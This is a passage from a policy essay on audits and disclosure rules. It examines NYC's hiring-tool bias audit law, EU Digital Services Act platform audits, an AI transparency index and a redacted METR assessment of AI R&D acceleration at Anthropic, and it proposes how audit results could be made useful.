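3. It must tell candidates that it will use the tool and which qualifications the tool assesses.

Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool selects women half as often as men can comply by publishing that fact. The duties fall on employers, not the vendors who build the tools, because the city has little power over companies based elsewhere. According to Mondaq's *Navigating New York City's Law On Use Of AI In Hiring*, auditors need no approval from the city, and the law does not cover tools that search for people who have not yet applied.

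The weakest part of the law is its test for which tools need an audit. A tool needs one only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same software for scoring applications. One gives the score 40% of the weight, and experience and the interview 30% each, so it needs an audit. The other gives the interview 40% and the score 30%, so it doesn't. The software could be equally biased in both cases, and applicants can't see the weights.

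Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and applicants have no formal way to challenge the decision. In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) analysed 46 public comments on the city's final draft of the rules. Civil society groups often asked the city to delete the words "substantially assist", which the coverage test depends on, warning that employers could use them to declare themselves exempt. Industry wanted to keep the words, and the city kept them.

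### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates (Wright and colleagues, 2024, *Null Compliance*). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, or may have concluded that theirs was not covered. Others may have sent their notices by email, or put the audit where nobody could find it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that complied but not those that broke the law. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One had stopped using such tools for New York jobs.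 Most of the sample came from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the count is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covered a longer period and found more audits, but the overall results were similar. The team found 116 audits in 44 reports up to November 2024, and only about 2% of the Fortune 500 had one. Just 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by a new one in 2024, though an employer that keeps using a tool needs a new audit every year. Some of the team work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has campaigned for stronger rules, but the team published its data and code for others to check.

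Many of the published audits were poor. One type used invented applicants, and in at least one case the auditor had produced their scores with a random number generator. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing, which can greatly change the results. If 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women pass, the impact ratio for women is 0.9. If the tool also rejected 50 applicants whose sex nobody recorded, and all of them were women, then only 45 of 150 women passed and the ratio is 0.6.

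Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if the missing applicants all belonged to the group in question and the tool had rejected them. The figure was 28% if the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others. These worst-case figures show how little the audits can rule out, but they don't measure how biased the tools are.

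Auditors were unhappy too. *Auditing Work* draws on 16 interviews with auditors and related advisers, many of whom said vendors were reluctant to hand over data. One client had no record of applicants' sex and assumed that half were women. Another interviewee said the city's guidance was so loose that a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Still, several thought the law had made companies talk about how they use AI, and one saw it as a bad first attempt that makes later ones possible.

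### Why silence can be safer than a bad result

An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.7 gives a rejected applicant's lawyer useful evidence. If publishing adds a 10% chance of a discrimination case that would cost $5 million, its expected cost is $500,000. The maximum fine for a single violation that lasts all year is $547,500, so if the city has a 1% chance of catching the employer, the expected cost of not publishing is about $5,500. Not publishing would still be slightly cheaper if the chance of the maximum fine were 90%.

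An employer with a ratio of 0.95 has much less to fear, and publishing may help its reputation. If employers reason this way, the public will mostly see good results. An employer with a bad result could also fix the tool or stop using it, as the law's supporters hoped. But it may be cheaper never to commission the audit, since a court cannot demand a document that doesn't exist. That calculation would change if the city counted a separate violation for every applicant, which the law leaves unclear. In 2025, the federal agency that enforces discrimination law stopped pursuing most cases based on unequal outcomes, but applicants can still sue.

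Some evidence suggests that employers hide bad results. Several auditors told the interviewers that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Auditors also believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, yet only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. One employer had taken down an audit with low ratios for two groups.

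The later study weakens this argument. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of published audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. One low ratio is less damning when an audit contains many, but quite a few employers still published figures that a lawyer could use. Selective publication is likely, but nobody has measured it because that would require the unpublished audits.

### The city checked the employers that had published

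The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints to enforce the law, and it received very few. People who don't know that software rejected them are unlikely to complain. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline never reached the department. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

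The department reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The choice of companies was a bigger problem than the missed violations, because all 32 came from lists by Cornell and the ACLU of employers with published audits, as Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Employers that had tried to comply therefore risked an investigation, while those that had posted nothing escaped this review.

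The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and declined to create a process for finding violators without waiting for complaints. That reasoning is circular, because the department had hardly looked for violations. Timko and Schmidt have an interest in stricter enforcement because their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits, but the department's position is hard to defend no matter whose account one accepts.

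### Thresholds that follow the danger

The case for exempting small firms rests on the assumption that they do less harm, and the evidence from finance is mixed. In 2010 Congress permanently excused companies below the $75 million line from the auditor's opinion on their controls. Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay estimated in 2017 that this saved the companies $388 million in audit fees over several years. But some of the companies had weak controls that they failed to disclose, and the researchers estimated the resulting loss of earnings at $719 million. An audit might not have prevented all of that loss, but the exemption clearly had a cost.

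The danger of a small AI developer is also easy to underestimate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) listed R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, among the frontier models of March 2025. DeepSeek had trained the model underlying R1 with roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirtieth of the Illinois threshold. A company with $5 million in revenue could also download a capable open model, remove its safeguards and sell access to it without ever facing an audit under Illinois law.

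Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and want governments to be able to change both the threshold and what it measures. This is sensible because a fixed computing threshold misses more dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed for the same result halves each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take a quarter of that in two years.

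A better arrangement would use revenue to decide which companies need a full company audit and test results to decide which models need closer checking. Suppose 200 small developers each pay $20,000 for a screening test for dangerous abilities, and the five whose models show worrying behavior then pay $500,000 each for a deeper evaluation. The total is $6.5 million, compared with $400 million for giving all 200 a $2 million audit. The state could pay the $4 million for screening, which would spare small, low-risk firms the expense. If it does, it should also choose the testers, so that developers cannot shop for lenient ones.

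The developers most likely to fail screening may not submit to it. Screening also cannot reach a foreign company that simply puts its model online. But when every company that sells in the state must take the test, an official can at least see which ones have not taken it.

### Tests of coverage that outsiders can check

New York could make it easier to tell what a missing audit means by changing which systems the law covers. Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, no matter how much weight the employer says it gives the result. Both employers in the earlier example would then need an audit. The drawback is that some employers would have to audit scores that barely affect anyone's chances.

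Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, and that the agency publish all audits in one place. With only a register, officials couldn't tell which other employers should have filed. The city could also require every employer above a certain size to sign a yearly declaration of whether it scores applicants with software. A false declaration would be much easier to punish than a missing web page. Vendors' customer lists would help officials decide which declarations to check.

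Frontier developers find it harder to avoid scrutiny because they are few and well known. Their revenue and computing use are also quantities rather than descriptions of how managers make decisions, although outsiders still depend on each company to report its computing use honestly.

Connecticut's 2026 law on hiring tools borrows from New York's but requires notices instead of bias audits, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). This is cheaper for employers, and they need not fear publishing a bad ratio. Applicants will learn that software was used to assess them, but not whether it tends to reject people like them. The law does let evidence of anti-bias testing count in discrimination cases, which gives careful employers some reason to test.

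### One audit for several regulators

A company that operates in many places can pay the same fixed cost several times. Suppose three states each require a $1 million audit, and $700,000 of each audit is spent collecting the same evidence. Three separate audits cost $3 million, but the total falls to $1.6 million if the states share the evidence and the auditor answers each state's remaining questions separately.

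*AI Audits*, a memo comparing the EU's Code of Practice with American bills from 2025, suggests that a developer could prepare one file for each model release, based on the report the Code already calls for, and attach any extra material each state wants. The Medical Device Single Audit Program is a working precedent. It allows one audit of a manufacturer to serve regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States, and those regulators jointly assess the audit organisations.

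The joint assessment is essential. If states accept each other's audits without it, developers will go to whichever state has the most lenient auditors, and the strictest state's law will lose its force. Each regulator should also keep the right to ask its own questions and reject a bad report. Sharing evidence preserves that right better than automatically accepting another state's conclusion, and still saves most of the money.

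### Checking employers that stay silent

New York's enforcement agency is now better equipped to look for violators. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. The agency already looks for violations of sick leave law. In February 2026 it sent letters to more than 56,000 employers, and it treats unusually low use of sick leave as evidence against an employer, according to National Law Review's *NYC Employers* (2026). The agency could do the same for hiring, starting with employers that attract thousands of applicants and buy scoring software but have posted no audit.

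If the agency identified 500 such employers and inspected 100 at random each year, each would have a 20% chance of inspection, and the expected fine for a year without publishing an audit would be up to $109,500. That is probably more than a simple bias audit costs, so it should persuade employers that are confused or merely saving money to comply. It would not persuade an employer that expects publication to cost it $500,000. To persuade that employer, the city would need higher fines, or a short period in which an employer that publishes a bad result and fixes the tool faces no city penalty. Broader protection from lawsuits, like the provision California's legislators removed from SB 813, would go too far.

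### Finding out what silence means

Illinois could answer the question about fixed costs fairly easily by asking each developer in 2028 to report its audit fee and the hours its staff spent, then comparing the burden on the smallest and largest companies. If the smallest spend well under 1% of revenue on audits, legislators could lower the threshold without much worry. If they spend 5%, the state should share the cost or simplify the audit.

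To find out which firms escape the cost, New York would have to inspect employers that have published nothing. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) ordered a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees, and researchers could add a random sample of 300 of these employers to it. The agency's commissioner could subpoena the records, and one team could then calculate impact ratios for every employer that scores applicants, whether or not the employer thinks the law covers it.

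If most of the 300 use scores but give them slightly too little weight to meet the legal definition, the city should change the definition. If many use covered tools and their ratios are much worse than the published ones, employers are hiding bad results, and the city needs higher fines and more inspections. If the unpublished ratios are about as good as the published ones, most of these employers are probably confused or avoiding the expense, and clear guidance with a cheap standard audit would do more good than tougher enforcement.

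## When published audit results change conduct

Making silent employers publish their audits is worthwhile only if somebody acts on the results. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared 18 policies that force organisations to publish facts about themselves, such as nutrition labels, school report cards and ratings of how easily cars roll over. Many of these policies had failed. The successful ones, they argued, worked through a cycle:

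1. Somebody with a decision to make gets the information in time and understands it.
2. That person has a real choice, and chooses differently because of the information.
3. The organisation feels the effect and knows what caused it.
4. It responds by improving its conduct.

The cycle can break at any step. For example, a job applicant may understand the poor results of a New York employer's bias audit but still apply because they need the job.

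### Restaurant grades

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. This fits the cycle almost perfectly. Diners see the grade at the door, understand what it means and can usually find another restaurant nearby. Owners notice when they lose customers and can guess that the grade is the reason.

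Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose by about 5% and that restaurants' revenue came to depend more on their hygiene. They also found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. For years, people cited their study as the standard proof that disclosure protects people.

Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the illness figures in 2019 with better data, and the 20% result did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades began, so illness there would have fallen anyway. Other counties in Southern California, which had not changed their grading, showed the same apparent benefit.

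The rise in inspection scores is ambiguous too, because an inspector may hesitate to give an 89 when a 90 earns an A. In 2012 Ho found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A, which made the grades of little use for choosing between them. The grades probably influenced diners and restaurant owners, but nobody has shown that they kept people out of hospital.

Drinking water provides better evidence. A 1996 American law made water utilities report their violations to customers every year, and the larger utilities had to mail the reports. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 utilities in Massachusetts and estimated in 2008 that the mailing requirement cut violations by 30% to 44%. Few people can change their water supplier, so the utilities were presumably worried about complaints and local politics. Readers can therefore have some influence even when they can't switch suppliers.

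### Who would use an AI audit report

An AI audit report has several possible readers, and they need different things from it.

| Reader | Decision | What the reader needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Whether to investigate or order a fix | The full report and the evidence | May lack staff or political support |
| Insurer | Whether to offer cover, and at what price | The likelihood and size of losses | Has no reason to care about damage beyond the policy limit |
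| Business customer | Which model to buy and how to use it | The version and settings that the auditor tested | Much of the harm may fall on other people |
| Court | Whether the developer took reasonable care | What the auditor tested, when and how | Usually acts after the harm |
| Public | Whether to use the product, complain or vote for new rules | A short conclusion in plain language | Cannot avoid other people's use of a dangerous model |

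For audits of hiring software, the business customer is probably the most useful reader, because an employer can switch vendors. But people can't protect themselves from the most severe risks of frontier models by giving up a chatbot, since someone else could still use it to help make a pathogen. The regulator has to be the main reader of audits of those risks, so it matters a good deal whether officials get the full text.

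### What Europe requires platforms to publish

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has produced the largest collection of published technology audits. Article 37 covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, Google Search and Booking.com. Every year they must pay an independent auditor to check all their main duties, from handling reports of illegal content to assessing "systemic" risks such as harm to children. The audit also covers any commitments they make under the Act's voluntary codes (Zornetta, 2026, *Beyond Self-Reporting*).

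The auditor must reach a reasonable level of assurance, according to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*. The auditor must not have sold the platform related consulting services in the previous year, and must not audit it for more than ten years in a row. *Auditing Recommender Systems* quotes the three possible opinions: "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative". An auditor who gives either of the last two must recommend specific measures and a timeframe for them.

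The platform then has a month to adopt a report on how it will carry out the recommendations. If it declines to follow one, it must give its reasons and describe what else it will do about the breach. It must publish the audit and its response within three months of receiving the audit. It may cut confidential material from the public version, but it must send the complete version to the European Commission and explain the cuts. This rule is stricter than the one in Illinois, which entitles officials only to the developer's redacted copy.

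EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). The consulting firm FTI audited X, and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* notes that many of the large firms already had relationships with the platforms.

The figures below come from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG is one of the auditors, so it has an interest in showing that the system works.

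| | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Reports compared | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 84% | 83% |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Conclusions on single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall audit opinions are almost useless for comparing platforms, because a negative conclusion on one duty is normally enough to make the overall opinion negative. If every platform had an independent 6% chance of failing each of 50 duties, only about one platform in 22 would avoid a negative opinion.

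The conclusions on single duties are more informative. In 2025 auditors most often failed platforms on their duty to tell people promptly about their decisions on reported content and how to appeal, with negative conclusions in 43% of the reports. But some results are odd. In the first round, Wikipedia's report was the only one without any negative conclusions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. A year later Wikipedia had the highest share of negative conclusions, and the only platform with a fully positive opinion was the pornography site Stripchat. Conduct may have changed, but the results probably also depend on how each auditor reads the law.

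### Why fewer failures may not mean better conduct

KPMG calls the drop in negative conclusions from 11% to 6% a steady improvement. Some of that improvement may be real, since auditors reported better compliance with the rules on transparency reports and manipulative design. But the percentages exclude every duty on which the auditor declined to reach a conclusion, and auditors often decline when the Commission is investigating the platform.

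Suppose auditors reach 100 conclusions, 11 of them negative. The Commission then starts investigating five of the duties that platforms failed, and the auditors stop giving conclusions on them. That leaves six negative conclusions out of 95, so the negative share falls from 11% to about 6% although no platform has improved. This example doesn't prove that the real drop happened this way. KPMG could test that by comparing only the duties on which auditors reached a conclusion in both years.

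The auditors declined to give a conclusion because the Commission may have important evidence that they have not seen. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds no legal basis for declining. His argument is stronger, because an auditor can always give a conclusion on the available evidence and warn readers that the Commission may know more. FTI did reach conclusions on X while the Commission was investigating the platform.

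Holznagel found other serious weaknesses in the first round. EY agreed with Meta not to give opinions on what the law means. It copied its criteria for Facebook from the legal text, sometimes adding Facebook's own definition of a vague term. Auditors mostly reviewed how platforms had assessed their risks and did not judge whether they had identified the right ones. EY, KPMG and Deloitte also declined to give any assurance on the design or operation of the algorithms. KPMG's later finding that no platform got a negative conclusion on recommender systems in 2025 is therefore not very reassuring.

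Auditors can also interpret the same duty differently and all pass their clients. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how auditors checked eight platforms' compliance with the rules on influencers' advertising. All eight passed, though the auditors seemed to disagree about what the rules required and how thoroughly to check.

Even a weak audit can reveal how a platform applies its rules. The Facebook audit showed that the company considers a decision on a user's complaint "timely" if it comes within 72 hours. It also showed that Facebook starts restricting users after they post illegal content seven times in a year, and that the first restriction lasts 24 hours. Campaigners and regulators can now argue about whether those limits are strict enough. Zornetta studied all 19 reports from the first round and found large discrepancies in how platforms carried out their transparency duties,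 so compulsory reporting had not made their published figures reliable.

### What platforms did about bad findings

FTI's audit of X was the most critical of the first round. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems, content moderation and advertising affected systemic risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these risks, arguing that the Commission might later disagree with them. It then hired a different auditor, BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. Albert asks whether platforms have already captured the audit system. One case can't establish that, but changing auditors gave X a legal way to replace a negative finding with no conclusion.

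Changing auditors does not always bring a more lenient report. KPMG audited AliExpress, the Chinese online marketplace, in the first round, and FTI audited it in the third. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that AliExpress rated its fraud risk "very low", while FTI concluded that the company had not shown that its measures against illegal and counterfeit goods were effective enough.

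FTI also failed Pornhub on protecting minors for the second year in a row, because Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age verification. It says age checks would threaten users' privacy and drive people to less safe sites, and two published failures did not change its decision.

The Commission can fine platforms up to 6% of their worldwide turnover, and it fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules. But such fines depend on the Commission's own investigations, so a platform can treat a bad audit as merely an opinion until the Commission acts. Scott and Jahangir add that several companies, including Meta and TikTok, have changed how they score risks, which has made reports harder to compare from year to year. Such changes make it difficult for readers to notice when nothing has improved.

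### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers lead, measures how much AI developers publish. Its third edition, released in December 2025, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. These cover how a company builds its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. Some companies prepared their own reports for the index, and the researchers collected public information on the others.

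The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney scored 14. Part of the drop may be because the researchers added new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Companies published the least about their training data, their computing power and what happens after people start using their models.

Suppose one developer runs a single weak test of whether its model helps with biological weapons and describes it fully, while another runs 50 good tests and keeps them secret. A transparency index would rank the first developer higher, though the second may be much more careful. The scores also don't show whether the published information is true. An auditor could check that, which is a good reason to have both audits and an index.

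Leading AI companies tended to score near the middle. The researchers suggested that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little to gain from a high one. If that is right, the third step of Fung, Graham and Weil's cycle is weak, because scoring 60 rather than 35 makes little difference to a company.

### A striking conclusion with most of the evidence removed

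On November 5, 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's researchers had spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They thought most of the acceleration probably came from using AI to do AI research.

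Anthropic allowed METR to publish these conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had submitted a report of about 100 pages. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a road map for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat. In his view, publishing them would have increased the risks METR was worried about.

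The second reason is convenient for Anthropic, because keeping the details from competitors also protects its lead, but it could still be correct. It is a good argument against full publication, but a much weaker one against showing the full report to a government official bound by confidentiality.

Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a METR forecast that readers have to take partly on trust. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development.) METR published an estimate that benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8. It also said it had seen no sign of a significant bottleneck to progress over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this second claim, so readers have to rely almost entirely on METR's judgement for the most alarming part of the forecast.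 METR admitted that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail.

The report still had some effect. METR wrote that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration, which few outsiders could have known. McCandlish accepted many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, along with new safety and security measures. But publication puts pressure on a company only if the people it depends on dislike what they read. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and an investor might well see faster progress as good news.

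### Conditions for useful disclosure

These cases suggest six conditions for publishing audit results in a way that could change what a company does.

1. **The auditor names a criterion that the company could fail.** EY's copy of the law did not tell readers what would count as a breach at Facebook. FTI, by contrast, used specific readability tests to judge whether X's terms were clear enough.
2. **The report states its scope and the auditor's access.** EY disclosed that it gave no assurance on YouTube's algorithms, but on page 7 of a very long report. Limits as important as this belong beside the conclusion.
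3. **Negative findings stay on the record.** After METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it expected Anthropic to revise the public version, so it updated its review. METR published the original review next to the updated one, with an account of the differences, so the revision did not erase what it had first written. A new auditor should likewise have to say what happened to its predecessor's negative findings.
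4. **The auditor describes the redactions, and a regulator sees the full text.** METR could tell readers when a finding depended on evidence that Anthropic had removed. In 2025 it had seen both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a company report, as METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains, so it could compare them. Readers can't make that comparison, which is why the DSA sends the complete version to officials.
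5. **The company has to respond to each finding.** The DSA requires this, and X's refusal is public as a result. A stronger rule would let the regulator order a fix if the company's reasons are poor.
6. **Somebody checks again.** Pornhub's second failure is public because FTI repeated the audit. The later check should use the same measure as the first, or the company can change the scale and claim progress.

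Meeting all six conditions would not guarantee better conduct, because a court, customer or official must also be willing to use the result. The evidence for the fifth and sixth conditions is particularly thin, because platforms have been through only three rounds of audits and the Commission has been slow to act on systemic risks.

### The case for confidential reports

Some people want only the auditor, the company and perhaps the state to see audit reports. Staff may speak more openly if they don't expect their doubts to be published. Describing a weakness in a developer's security publicly could help a thief. A company that expects bad publicity may also hire a lenient auditor or avoid looking for problems. Bank examiners keep their ratings secret partly because a bad rating could start a run on the bank.

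Publishing results can also make conduct worse. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing heart surgery death rates for each hospital and surgeon. David Dranove and colleagues estimated in 2003 that this led doctors and hospitals to avoid sicker patients, and that those patients had worse outcomes as a result. Similarly, an AI developer whose incident count is published could make it harder for staff to report incidents.

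Aviation has a compromise between publishing mistakes and protecting the people who report them. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons, and pilots who report unintentional violations can usually avoid a penalty. An AI auditor could protect employees in the same way and still publish what went wrong. It could also give the developer 90 days to fix a security weakness before describing it publicly.

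Complete secrecy is harder to defend because outsiders could not tell whether the officials who read the report had acted on it. Secrecy works only if those officials act in time, and at Silicon Valley Bank officials acted too late.

### Testing whether publication matters

The Commission is evaluating the whole DSA. It will accept evidence until January 22, 2027, and aims to finish by November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026). It could use the next round of audits to find out whether companies change their conduct when people read the published results.

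Suppose the round contains 80 negative conclusions. The Commission could pick 40 at random and send a one-page summary of each to the platform's largest advertisers and to consumer groups. The other 40 would appear only in the usual long reports. A year later, testers who did not know which findings had received the extra publicity would use the platforms to check whether each problem remained. If platforms had fixed 30 of the publicised problems and 20 of the others, auditors should write for advertisers and consumers as well as officials. If they had fixed 20 of each, the Commission would do better to spend its money on enforcement.

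Frontier developers could help test whether audit findings should be kept confidential. An embedded evaluator could take the problems whose disclosure would not help an attacker, publish a random half at once, and give the company six months to deal with the rest in private. The evaluator would record how quickly the company fixed each problem and whether employees became less willing to talk after the first half was published.
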